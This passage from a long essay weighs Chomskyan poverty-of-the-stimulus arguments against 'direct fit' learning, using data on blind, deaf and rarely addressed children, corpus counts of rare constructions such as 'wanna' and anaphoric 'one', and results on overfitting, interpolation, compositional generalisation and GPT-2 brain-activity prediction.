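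Lex Fridman, who interviewed him, objected that language is already compressed. The sentence "Grandma is coming on Friday" is under 30 bytes, yet a child could watch the kitchen all week without learning that she is coming. Written text also contains repetition, so a fair comparison would use the compressed sizes of the text and the visual data.

### What people do with it, and what they keep

People act on far less information than their senses deliver. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks such as typing, perception and memorising and found that people perform them at about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this is the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it doesn't count. A fast typist presses about ten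 keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English spelling is so predictable.

Over a four-year-old's waking life, 10 bits a second adds up to 72 million bytes, about two million times less than the visual input at Koch's rate. Zheng and Meister's figure is a reason not to assume that the brain uses everything the eyes send it. It is not an upper limit on learning, because they measured what people do, and children may learn things that don't affect their behaviour until much later.

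In 2019, Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated how much information an adult has learned about English. Their best guess was 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. About 12 million of those bits were for the meanings of words. The sounds of 40,000 words took 400,000 bits, and knowing how common each word is took 80,000. Syntax took about 700 bits, with an upper estimate below 1,500. They estimated the amount for syntax by counting the ways to group the words in a set of example sentences and working out how much information a speaker needs to pick the right grouping for each sentence.

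| Quantity | Approximate size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Signals from the eyes by age four, at 10 bytes a second per fibre | 1,000 trillion |
| The same, at one byte a second per fibre | 100 trillion |
| 22 million words, typed out | 130 million |
| Behaviour at 10 bits a second, by age four | 72 million |
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.6 million |
| The part of that knowledge that is syntax | 90 |

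These numbers do not show that 22 million words are enough to teach a child 700 bits of syntax, though a critic of Chomsky could use them to argue that. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much a speaker knows, not whether the child's input contains that information. Choosing between the two rules for the question about the tall man takes only one bit, but a child cannot get that bit from sentences that fit both rules. The 700 bits also exclude the knowledge that sentences have nested groups, because Mollica and Piantadosi counted only ways of arranging words into those groups.

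### Blind children

Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of the data in LeCun's calculation, but they still learn to speak. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described three such children. The children said their first words a little late, but by age three their language was much like that of sighted children.

One of them, Kelli, even understood "look", which she took to mean finding out about something with her hands, not merely touching it. When an experimenter told blindfolded sighted children of about three to "look up", they turned their faces upwards. Kelli, given the same instruction, kept her head still and reached up with her hands. When the experimenter told her to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it briefly. When she was then allowed to look, she explored it with her hands.

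Landau and Gleitman first tried to explain this by what was within Kelli's reach when her mother used each verb. That didn't distinguish "look" and "see" well enough from other verbs, so they turned to the kinds of sentence her mother used each verb in. If they were right, Kelli was using grammar to work out what words meant. Hasson and colleagues' appeal to the senses would be more useful for explaining grammar if children instead used what they perceive to work out the structure of sentences.

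The blind children were slow to use auxiliaries such as "can" and "will". Landau and Gleitman linked this to their mothers' speech, which had more commands and fewer yes-or-no questions than the speech of sighted children's mothers. These questions put the auxiliary first, where it is easy to notice. Three children are too few to establish the link, but the finding suggests that the kinds of sentence children heard mattered more for this part of grammar than what they could see.

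Nativists cite blind children as evidence that the volume of sensory data has little to do with grammar. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that visual input is not necessary for normal language development, which is one reason they train their networks only on text. A supporter of direct fit can reply that blind children still touch things, move about and talk with people, and that sighted children might get from vision some of the help that blind children get in other ways. This is a reasonable defence of experience in general, but a supporter who makes it can no longer rely on most of the data in LeCun's estimate, which is nearly all visual.

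A commenter on the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any comparison between people's sensory data and a model's training data should include deafblind people. In 1986, the linguist Carol Chomsky tested three deafblind adults who had learned to follow speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face. Their command of English was close to normal. Some had been able to see and hear for more than a year as infants, so they had not learned language entirely by touch.

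### Children whom adults seldom address

Parents in many Western families speak to small children in short, clear sentences about whatever is in front of them. Researchers call speech addressed to children "child-directed speech" to distinguish it from speech that children overhear. The Kaluli and Samoan children mentioned earlier hear little child-directed speech but still learn to speak.

Researchers have measured how much children hear in two other communities where adults rarely talk to infants. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues found from observations of daily life that the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, spent less than a minute of each daylight hour talking to any one child under four. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson made day-long recordings of ten children aged three or under in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico. Each hour, the children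 heard about 3.6 minutes of speech addressed to them and about 21 minutes addressed to other people. They started to babble, say words and combine them at about the same ages as Western children.

To a nativist, these children show that language develops without much help from adults. But the Tseltal children still heard about 25 minutes of speech an hour, so a supporter of direct fit can say they had plenty of data, even though most of it was meant for someone else. Babbling and first word combinations come long before children ask questions with a clause inside the subject, so these milestones do not show when Tseltal children master the harder parts of their grammar.

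The amount of child-directed speech seems to affect vocabulary. In 2013, Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald studied 29 Spanish-speaking families in the United States and found that toddlers who heard more speech addressed to them knew more words. The amount of speech they overheard made no such difference. Mollica and Piantadosi think most of what a speaker stores is about words, so one would expect extra input to help vocabulary most.

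### Deaf children with no language to copy

Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many of those parents do not sign. Their children see as much of the world as anyone else, and they invent gesture systems that researchers call home sign.

Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have filmed such children since the 1970s. The children put gestures together in consistent orders. For instance, they usually indicated the object of an action before gesturing the action itself. They also joined two ideas in one sequence of gestures. Their mothers mostly made one gesture at a time while speaking. In 1998, Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four deaf children in the United States with four in Taiwan, and found that the children's gestures were more like each other's than like their own mothers'.

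Nativists count this structure as the children's own contribution, but its source may not be specific to language. Goldin-Meadow and other colleagues later asked hearing adults who spoke English, Turkish, Spanish or Chinese to describe events using only their hands. Most gestured the actor first, then the thing acted on, then the action, whatever the word order of their own language. This order may come from how people think about events in general.

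Whatever children are born with, they need to encounter a language early to build a full grammar. None of the home signers Goldin-Meadow studied as children invented anything as rich as English or American Sign Language. Deaf people who first meet a sign language in late childhood or later usually have lasting difficulty with parts of its grammar, even after decades of using it.

In Nicaragua, deaf children developed their gestures into a shared language. Before the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A new school in Managua then brought about 50 deaf children together, and hundreds more arrived over the next few years. The teachers taught them Spanish through lip-reading, with little success. The children combined the gestures they used among themselves into a common system, and younger children who arrived later learned it from them.

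In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked 30 of these signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and rolls down a steep street. When hearing Nicaraguans described it in Spanish, they moved a hand downwards while turning it, showing the rolling and the descent together. Most signers from the first group of children did the same. Those who had joined the school later usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down, one after the other. They had learned from the first group, but they split what that group had expressed in one movement into parts they could combine in new ways.

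Something similar can happen in one family. Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport studied Simon, a deaf boy whose deaf parents had learned American Sign Language late and made many mistakes in it. His parents got certain parts of verbs of motion right about 70 per cent of the time. Simon, who had hardly any other source for the language, got them right nearly 90 per cent of the time. Nativists think children like Simon and the younger Nicaraguan signers impose a grammar on poor input. Supporters of general learning think these children tend to look for reusable parts and make inconsistent patterns regular, a tendency that might apply outside language too.

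Either explanation requires the learner to do more than reproduce what it has seen. Hasson and colleagues can accept this, because they allow for strong priors from the genome, regularisation and goals such as being understood. But in that case, the learner's biases, rather than the richness of their input, explain why the younger signers split the movement in two. The process also took several groups of children, each starting from what the last had made, so it doesn't show that one child could create a complete grammar alone.

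## Whether the sentences that decide between grammars reach the child

A child who has heard 30 million words, which is within the range of estimates for the first five years, has heard 6 million sentences, assuming five words a sentence. Yang and colleagues looked for sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", which can show a learner whom "herself" may refer to, and put their rate at 0.067 per cent. At that rate, the child would have heard about 4,000 of them. The same researchers put the rate of sentences that would decide the rule for when "want to" can become "wanna" at zero. At that rate, the child would never hear one, however many sentences it heard.

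The rate of 0.067 per cent comes from a collection in which about three-quarters of the material is transcribed speech, much of it film and television subtitles, and the rest is simple writing such as children's stories. Speech to a particular child could have a different rate.

The amount of speech a child hears matters most for constructions that are very rare but not absent. Suppose that speakers use such a construction at random, once in a million sentences. A child who hears 6 million sentences can expect six examples and has about one chance in 400 of hearing none. A child at the bottom of Frank's range, who hears 6 million words or 1.2 million sentences, has a 30 per cent chance of hearing none. If children who heard none learned the construction anyway, they would be the evidence that a defender of Chomsky needs.

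### Four constructions

For decades, few linguists asked how often children hear the sentences that decide between grammars. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) examined the four best examples they could find of things children supposedly learn without hearing such sentences. They argued that nativists have to show that this evidence is missing, and used the phrase "by and large" to illustrate what that would take. Nothing else in English has the same structure, so nobody could infer from other sentences that the phrase is grammatical. If someone knew it without ever having heard it, that would be ideal evidence for nativism.

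Pullum and Scholz searched the *Wall Street Journal*, novels, an Oscar Wilde play, and some transcripts of television and of speech to children. They assumed that a construction almost absent from children's input would also be almost absent from other English, and they called their searches pilot studies. Sampson (2002) agreed with nearly all of their argument, but conceded in *Exploring the richness of the stimulus* that newspapers and novels are not representative of speech to children.

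The first example was the psychologist Peter Gordon's finding that children aged three to six would say the compound "mice-eater" but not "rats-eater". He found only three compounds with irregular plurals like "mice" in a million words of text, which seemed too few to have taught children the difference. Pullum and Scholz replied that adults do put regular plurals in compounds, as in "drinks trolley" and "securities-dealer", so the rule that children were supposed to know is not a rule of English.

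Pullum and Scholz's second example was the string of auxiliaries in "It may have been raining". The linguist John Kimball had reported that a sample of more than a million written sentences contained no such string. Pullum and Scholz found such strings in almost every novel they searched, about once every 3,000 to 4,000 sentences. *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, has "You must have been thinking again". They also doubted that children need to hear the full string. A child who has learned from shorter sentences which form of the verb follows "may", which follows "have" and which follows "been" can combine these patterns to produce it.

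The third was the word "one", which led to a longer dispute described below. The fourth was Chomsky's question about the tall man. The 180th question in the *Wall Street Journal* files was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?", where moving the first verb would have given "Am what I doing is in the shareholders' best interest?" Pullum and Scholz found three more such questions in one recording of adults talking to a two-year-old called Nina, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" A child who always moved the first verb would expect "Where was the other dolly that in here is?"

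Pullum and Scholz estimated that at least 1 per cent of the questions children hear can decide between the grammars. Using Hart and Risley's figures, they calculated that even a child in the poorest group hears 10 million words by the age of three, including some 750,000 questions. At 1 per cent, 7,500 of those questions would decide between the grammars, or 750 if the estimate was ten times too high. They asked why 750 would not be enough, and left it to nativists to answer.

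### Fourteen questions to Nina

Legate and Yang (Charles Yang, not the Yang of Yang and colleagues) replied to Pullum and Scholz in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (2002). They pointed out that Pullum and Scholz had used the one recording of Nina, out of 56, with the most questions that could decide between the grammars. In all 56, adults said 46,499 sentences, of which 20,651 were questions. Fourteen of these questions could decide between the grammars, and all fourteen began with a word like "where" or "what". In the recordings of Adam, Legate and Yang found four such questions among 20,372 sentences. Neither child's recordings contained a yes-or-no question like "Is the man who is tall happy?"

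Some of the eighteen sentences may not count, because a child could take "what" to be the subject of "What is the animal that says cockadoodledoo?", in which case no verb has moved.

To judge whether this was enough, Legate and Yang looked for another choice between two grammars that children settle at about the same age. English-speaking children often leave out subjects, as in "Want cookie", until they are about three. Many linguists think children learn that English requires a subject from sentences like "There is a cat outside", where "there" only fills the subject's place. In a sample of 11,214 sentences spoken to children, 140 (1.2 per cent) were of this kind. The sentences that show German and Dutch children where to put the verb are about as common, and those children also master the rule at around three. Legate and Yang concluded that children need the deciding evidence in about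 1.2 per cent of the sentences they hear to settle a choice by that age.

Fourteen in 46,499 sentences is 0.030 per cent, one fortieth of 1.2 per cent. Legate and Yang give 0.068 per cent, but that is a share of questions, while 1.2 per cent is a share of all sentences. The next table applies the various rates to a child who hears 6 million sentences.

| Deciding sentences | Where researchers counted them | Rate | Expected in 6 million sentences |
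|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all kinds | Yang and colleagues' speech and text | 0.22% | 13,000 |
| Questions, all kinds | Speech to Nina | 0.030% | 1,800 |
| Questions, all kinds | Speech to Adam | 0.020% | 1,200 |
| Yes-or-no questions only | Speech to Nina and Adam | None in 66,871 | Probably under 270 |
| Sentences with "herself" or "himself" | Yang and colleagues' speech and text | 0.067% | 4,000 |
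| "Wanna" | None to count | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row has a range because such questions could occur even though the sample contained none. If the true rate were above about one in 22,000, a sample of 66,871 sentences would have had at least a 95% chance of containing an example. The rate could be just below that, which would still give a child some 270 examples. So even these counts don't confirm Chomsky's remark that a person might go through most of life without encountering such a question.

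The two sides' estimates are also closer than they sound. If a child hears Pullum and Scholz's 750,000 questions by the age of three, the rates for Nina and Adam imply that about 510 and 340 of them, respectively, decide between the grammars. These figures are not far below Pullum and Scholz's cautious estimate of 750. Their disagreement is over whether a few hundred examples are enough.

Legate and Yang's comparison is the only serious attempt in this exchange to answer that, but it is rough. They assume that children stop dropping subjects as soon as they have heard enough evidence. Some psychologists think that children drop subjects because long sentences are hard for them to say. If so, children may have learned the rule earlier and from fewer examples. Legate and Yang also report that French children learn where to put the verb by 18 months, from sentences that occur at a rate of 7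 per cent. If children everywhere hear similar amounts of speech each month, French children hear about three times as many deciding sentences before learning their rule as English-speaking children do before learning theirs, so the number of examples needed varies from rule to rule. Still, a threefold difference is small beside a fortyfold one, and Legate and Yang are probably right that direct evidence for the question rule is thin.

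They went on to conclude that structure dependence is innate, which assumes that a child would need to hear deciding questions to learn it. Pullum and Scholz had chosen not to challenge this assumption, so both sides argued only about how often such questions occur. But Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier's learner, given a sample of Adam's input that contained none of these questions, chose a grammar that accepts them. If children can do something similar, even a rate of zero would not show that anything about grammar is innate.

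Legate and Yang also argued that a child without innate guidance would have to reject endless other rules, such as moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. Scholz and Pullum replied in *Searching for arguments to support linguistic nativism* that this was a different argument, based on the general fact that evidence underdetermines theories. A preference for simple rules would exclude the prime-number rule, though perhaps not the rule of moving the first "is".

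### "Another one"

Suppose Alice is holding a red glass and someone says "John has a blue glass, but Alice doesn't have one." If "one" meant "glass", the sentence would be false, so it must mean "blue glass". The linguist C. L. Baker argued in 1978 that "one" always stands for a phrase, and that children rarely encounter situations like this that would teach them the rule. A noun on its own, like "glass", can also be a phrase. But Baker ruled out using "one" to replace a noun without the words that complete its meaning, as in "The student of chemistry was more thoroughly prepared than the one of physics", which he took to be ungrammatical.

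Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003), in *What infants know about syntax but couldn't have learned*, tested 24 infants aged about 18 months. Each infant saw a picture of, for example, a yellow bottle and heard "Look! A yellow bottle." Then a yellow bottle and a blue one appeared side by side. Infants who heard "What do you see now?" looked longer at the new, blue bottle. Those who heard "Do you see another one?" looked longer at the yellow bottle, as if "one" meant "yellow bottle". Other infants heard "Do you see another bottle?" and had no clear preference, so those who heard "another one" were probably not taking "one" to mean just "bottle".

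Lidz and colleagues also checked what adults had said to Adam and Nina. They found 792 cases where "one" referred back to something already mentioned, but only two of these showed that it had to stand for more than a noun. Four others were ungrammatical, so there were more misleading examples than helpful ones. The researchers concluded that the infants' knowledge must be innate.

Regier and Gahl (2004), in *Learning the unlearnable*, replied that a child could learn from never hearing certain uses of a word. If "one" could mean just "bottle", adults would sometimes say "another one" about a bottle of a different colour. By the size principle, a child who only ever hears "another one" used about matching bottles gains more evidence for the narrower meaning each time.

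In 2009, Stephani Foraker, Regier and other colleagues applied the same idea to Baker's rule. In the data they gave their Bayesian learner, ordinary nouns often came with words that complete their meaning, as in "side of the road", while "one" did not. From this difference, the learner inferred that "one" replaces a whole phrase. It needed no innate rule about "one", but the researchers had to give it other knowledge about language, including the difference between words that complete a noun's meaning and words that only add a description. They acknowledged that they had not explained how a child gets that knowledge.

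All of this work took Baker's rule for granted. Payne, Pullum and colleagues (2013), in *Anaphoric one and its implications*, checked it against the British National Corpus, 100 million words of mostly written English, and found 518 examples of "one" or "ones" followed by a phrase with "of". In one example, a woman's eyes met "the disconcerted ones of the team manager". In many, the "of" phrase completes the noun's meaning, as "of chemistry" does in "student of chemistry".

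Payne and colleagues think "the one of physics" sounds wrong only because English speakers prefer an alternative. The corpus has seven examples of "physics student" and one of "student of physics". Their evidence against a general ban on such phrases is strong, but it is weaker for Baker's own sentence. They found no example in the corpus where "one" stands for "student" in such a phrase, and the one they found on the web may not have been written by a native speaker.

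If they are right, Foraker's learner mistook a rare form for an impossible one because the form was absent from a small sample. The 518 examples amount to about five per million words, so a sample of 100,000 words would probably contain none. A child who hears 10 million words could expect to hear about 50, if speech to children is similar.

Payne and colleagues also rejected both deciding cases that Lidz and colleagues had found, because "one" in those cases, as in Baker's sentence about Alice, is a number word like "two" and not the noun whose plural is "ones". They counted about 35 genuine deciding cases per million words in three written texts. If speech to children is similar, a child would hear between 350 and 1,000 by the age of three. They doubt that children need even these, since a learner who lets "one" stand for any description that fits the context will be right.

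The infants' preference for the yellow bottle still needs explaining. But adults can use "another one" for a bottle of either colour, so the experiment may have measured which meaning infants find more natural rather than a limit set by their grammar. Goldberg and Michaelis (2017), in *One Among Many*, also concluded that much of the research on "one" rested on faulty premises. "One" is a poor example for nativists to rely on, because their argument starts from the claim that children acquire the rule, and there may be no such rule for "one".

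### "Wanna"

The facts about "wanna" seem more secure. English speakers say "Who do you wanna help?" but not "Who do you wanna win?" The usual explanation is that "want" and "to" can't merge in the second question because there is a gap between them, where "Kim" would go in the answer "I want Kim to win". The first question has no gap there, since its answer would be "I want to help Kim".

However many correct sentences a child hears, none can directly show that the second question is impossible. Pullum and Scholz call such cases "stimulus absence" and separate them from the cases they examine, in which the deciding sentences exist but may be too rare. Yet according to studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children judge these questions as adults do by about age four.

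Children might still learn the ban indirectly. Suppose adults say "wanna" seven times out of ten wherever their grammar allows it. If it allowed "Who do you wanna win?", they would use the full "want to" in such questions only three times out of ten, so hearing six in a row with "want to" would favour the ban by about 1,400 to 1. The absence of "wanna" here is much more informative than the absence of "What will Selim sell his car and?", because people have an obvious occasion to say "wanna" and don't. But the child has to hear the difference between "want to" and "wanna" in rapid speech, and someone would need to count how often such questions come up.

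Children may also never consider the broad rule. Pullum and Scholz suggest this for a similar restriction, that "is" can shorten in "Jim's happy" but not at the end of "Kim is taller than Jim is". If children learn each pattern separately, they have no general rule to restrict. A child could likewise learn "wanna" as a separate verb from sentences like "I wanna go", where the person who wants is also the person who goes. That verb could not produce "Who do you wanna win?" with the intended meaning. Nativists can fairly ask why children would be so cautious here when they overextend other rules, as in "goed". But some children keep saying the forbidden form after they begin to judge it correctly, which is easier to explain if they learn the restriction gradually.

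### Counts and indirect evidence

A single clear example in a transcript can refute the claim that children never hear a construction, and Pullum and Scholz's searches were good enough for that. Counts can also put limits on how often a child hears the construction. They can't establish how many examples a learner needs, because that depends on the learner, and they can't show whether a child noticed and understood the examples it heard.

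Indirect evidence has to be counted differently. For a form that children never hear, the relevant count is how often adults could have used it but chose something else. For "wanna", a researcher would count questions like "Who do you want to win?" Indirect positive evidence may come from sentences that use a different construction. Pearl and Mis (2013), in *Induction problems, indirect positive evidence, and Universal Grammar*, note that earlier accounts of these learning problems typically overlooked such evidence. Listing the sentences can't show how much a learner would get from them. A more direct test, possible with a neural network but not with a child, is to remove every deciding sentence from the learner's input and see which rule it learns.

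## Whether interpolation can handle sentences never heard

A learner that interpolates between past examples needs some that are close to each new sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible strings of ten words. A child who has heard 6 million different ten-word sentences has heard about six in every 10³⁴ of these strings.

Nearly all those strings are gibberish, so this count overstates the problem. But if only 100 words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ sentences, and the child would have heard about six in every hundred trillion. With ten choices at each point, the child would have heard only six in every 10,000.

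Experience can therefore be dense only in a space that treats many different sentences as nearly the same. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier replaced each word in the speech to Adam with its part of speech, which left about nine sentences to each type. Grouping words into phrases compresses the space further, because "the man" and "the man who is tall" both count as noun phrases. In a space organised by phrases, "Is the man who is tall happy?" is close to "Is the man happy?" In a space that records only words and their order, the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" is about as close to "Is the man happy?" as the grammatical question is.

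So we need to know where the space comes from. Perfors and her co-authors gave their model the parts of speech. A network trained to predict words can learn much about these categories from text, because "cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts and it comes to treat them similarly. Phrases are harder. Chomsky thinks the child brings the expectation of phrases to the task, Hasson and colleagues think training produces a suitable space, and supporters of the general learner credit a preference for short descriptions. We can't tell which of them is right from the number of sentences a child hears.

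### Fitting every example and still predicting well

Hasson and colleagues rely on very large networks being able to fit their data closely without overfitting. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can happen. They trained models of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 examples. As the models grew, errors on new digits first fell, then rose. Errors peaked at about 10,000 adjustable features, just enough to reproduce every example, where the model did no better than guessing. With more features, errors fell again, below their earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

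At the peak, the model has hardly any choice about how to fit the examples, so it has to bend sharply to reach them all. A larger model can fit them in many ways, and the training method picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be smoother. The extra features help because they let the model find a smoother fit, and smoothness happens to suit pictures of digits. (Belkin and colleagues use "interpolation" to mean reproducing every training example exactly, which is different from predicting cases that lie between the examples.)

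Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a model can reproduce even the mistakes in its data without much harm. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of the input by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose that the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very slightly in a huge number of others. The smallest weights that fit the data then spread the mistakes thinly over the slight directions, where they barely affect any new prediction. With n examples, k important directions and R equally slight ones, the harm from the mistakes is roughly proportional to

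k/n + n/R

With 10,000 examples and 100 important directions, the sum is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 if there are a million slight directions, but 0.51 if there are only 20,000. The model therefore needs far more parameters than examples, contrary to the textbook advice. The slight directions must also be too faint, in total, to distort the real pattern.

These conditions are demanding. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether their result extends to deep neural networks, and *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that even in linear regression the effect generally disappears if the true relationship isn't linear. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes two worse outcomes. In tempered overfitting, the predictions are roughly right but noticeably less accurate. In catastrophic overfitting, the model reproduces every training example but gets nearly everything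 else wrong.

Benign overfitting also occurs outside neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced it with a polynomial containing powers of x up to 150, by penalising the higher powers more heavily. When fitted to points on a straight line, the polynomial produces a straight line, and it uses the higher powers only when the data can't be fitted well without them. Wilson calls a preference that rules nothing out a soft inductive bias. He recommends a learner that can represent almost anything but prefers what is simple, which is close to what Chater and Vitányi proposed for language.

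Wilson also uses a formula that limits how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on its training examples. If the rule takes K bits to write down and the learner has n independent examples, then with 95 per cent probability the difference in error rate is at most

√((0.69K + 3) / 2n)

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so a network can be any size as long as what it has learned can be written down briefly. For a grammar that takes 100,000 bits to write down and is learned from 6 million sentences, the difference between the error rates on heard and new sentences is at most 7.6 percentage points.

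These results all concern average performance on new cases from the same source as the old ones. The sentences that decide between grammars hardly affect that average. They made up 0.03 per cent of the speech to Nina, so a learner could get every one of them wrong and still be right about 99.97 per cent of what it heard. A guarantee that allows an average error of several per cent cannot rule out such a learner.

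It is also doubtful that the theory describes GPT-2, the language model Hasson and colleagues chose as their example. By Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb, a network needs at least one parameter per training example to reproduce every example, and more if each has many possible answers. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and about 8 billion words to predict. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear as researchers build larger language models. The theory may describe children better, because a brain with 100 trillion synapses that has heard 30 million words has over 3 million synapses per word, although only some of those synapses can be involved in language.

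### What counts as "between" the examples

The sine-wave network took in a single number, so it was easy to see whether a new case lay between old ones. For cases described by many numbers, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun used a standard geometrical definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). If each case has two measurements, you can plot the examples as dots on paper and stretch a rubber band around them. A new case inside the band is interpolation, and one outside it is extrapolation. Mathematicians call the region inside the band the convex hull, and the same definition works for any number of measurements.

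A new case falls outside the convex hull of the examples if it is even slightly more extreme than all of them in any direction, and each extra measurement adds more directions. For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a learner needs more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples before new points usually fall inside. FaceNet describes each face with 128 numbers, so by this formula it would need about 10¹⁷ photographs. It was trained on 200 million. Faces are not spread evenly through a ball, so this figure only indicates the scale.

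Balestriero and colleagues also measured real photographs. They randomly picked some of the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to describe each picture. With ten numbers, 90 per cent of new pictures from a large collection fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. With twenty, 26 per cent did, and with thirty, almost none did. They concluded that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, and that falling inside or outside the hull of the examples is a poor guide to whether a network will succeed.

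Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked in the wrong space. He compressed the activity of a network's last layer, which had 128 units, into as few as four or eight numbers, and the network classified pictures just as well. In this smaller space, most new pictures lay inside the hull. A picture's closeness to the training examples predicted success better than whether it was inside the hull. The activity of networks that were better at their task could be compressed into fewer numbers.

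This preserves a version of interpolation close to Hasson and colleagues' own, since they also wrote of proximity in a space the network learns. But it makes their claim harder to test. Nobody knows what the space looks like until training is over, so if a network handles a surprising sentence, defenders of the claim can always conclude that the sentence was close to something familiar. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure the distance first and then see whether the network succeeds. Bonnasse-Gahot related distance to success for handwritten digits and small photographs, not sentences.

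### "Jump twice"

New sentences mostly consist of old words in new combinations, and researchers can test whether a network handles such sentences by leaving chosen combinations out of its training. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni created SCAN, a collection of 20,910 simple commands such as "walk twice" and "look left and run", and trained networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the networks got more than 99 per cent of the rest right.

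Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on all the commands with other verbs, including "walk twice" and "run twice". Even the best network got only about 1 per cent of commands like "jump twice" right. People who learn a new verb have no such trouble. When the researchers did the same with "turn left", the networks got about 90 per cent right, probably because many other commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left. The training commands gave no such indirect evidence about how "jump" combines with other words, so nothing led the networks to place it close to "walk".

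The same networks could therefore appear to do very well or very badly depending on what the researchers left out. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) separates the amount of training from its variety by always using 100,000 examples but drawing them from between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct commands. Networks that saw fewer distinct commands did worse on new combinations. Similarly, a child who hears "Where's the ball?" for the thousandth time gets another example but not a new sentence.

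In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary network on about 100,000 miniature languages, each with made-up words and its own rules. For each language, the network was given a few examples and had to interpret commands it had not seen. After this training, it could learn another miniature language about as well as the adults they tested, who got around 80 per cent of the commands right, and it made some of the same mistakes. A version trained this way on SCAN made almost no errors with "jump". But the method still failed when the test required longer sequences or more complex sentence structures than the training had included.

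The network had no built-in rule for combining words, so its tendency to recombine them came from practice, making it a learned bias of the sort Cowie's enlightened empiricists describe. Children don't train on 100,000 artificial languages, though, and nobody has shown that ordinary life gives them equivalent practice. Researchers also disagree about how much the network learned. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) argues that networks trained this way recombine familiar pieces without truly composing them.

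SCAN has almost no grammar, but COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, uses English sentences. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical notation for its meaning. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) gives the original scores for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers got 96 to 99 per cent of familiar kinds of sentence right, but only 16 to 35 per cent of new combinations.

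Some of the hardest cases resemble the question about the tall man. In training, a phrase like "beside the tree" appears only in objects, as in "Emma saw the dog beside the tree". In the test, it appears in the subject, as in "The dog beside the tree slept". Perfors and colleagues' winning grammar would have handled this easily, because its definition of a noun phrase applies everywhere in a sentence. A transformer that has to discover noun phrases from the same evidence may learn something narrower, such as a rule that these phrases come after the verb.

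*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) raised accuracy on new structures in COGS from about 2 per cent to above 90 per cent by making the training sentences more diverse in type. This is good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn to put familiar phrases in unfamiliar places, and that narrow training data contributed a lot to early failures. The result supports Hasson and colleagues' emphasis on sampling widely, but it also makes the claim about children depend on whether their input has the right kind of variety. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) still describes large language models as unreliable with new combinations of familiar parts, even though their training text is vastly more varied than the speech any child hears.

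A network that passes such tests may still lack reusable parts. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which pairs of networks developed codes to cooperate. Some pairs handled unseen combinations even though their messages didn't combine parts consistently. Codes that did combine parts consistently were easier for a new network to learn, which fits the idea that languages acquire regular structure as each generation learns them from the last.

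### Predicting brain activity

If people learn language by direct fit, as language models do, the activity in their brains might resemble the activity in a model. Hasson's laboratory looked for such a resemblance in patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes on or in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein, Hasson and their colleagues published recordings of nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. They gave GPT-2 the transcript and fitted a formula to predict the signal at each electrode from the numbers GPT-2 produced for each word. They tested the formula on parts of the recording they had not used to fit it.

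The formula predicted some of the activity in language areas, including activity several hundred milliseconds before the speaker began a word. Goldstein and colleagues took this as evidence that listeners, like GPT-2, continually predict the next word. Signals after a word also depended on how surprising the word was.

Their 2024 study used a harder test. In three patients with many electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the brain involved in language, they fitted the formula to most of about 1,100 different words and tested it on the rest, so no test word appeared in the fit. The formula still predicted the brain's responses better than chance, and better than using the numbers for the most similar word in the fit. The researchers concluded that words have a similar arrangement in GPT-2 and in this part of the brain, which lets you estimate the response to one word from the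 responses to nearby words.

This is the kind of interpolation direct fit requires, but the words were new only to the formula. The patients had known them for years, and GPT-2's training data had included them many times. The study also doesn't show how the patients or GPT-2 would handle a grammatical construction they had never encountered, or how the patients came to have this arrangement.

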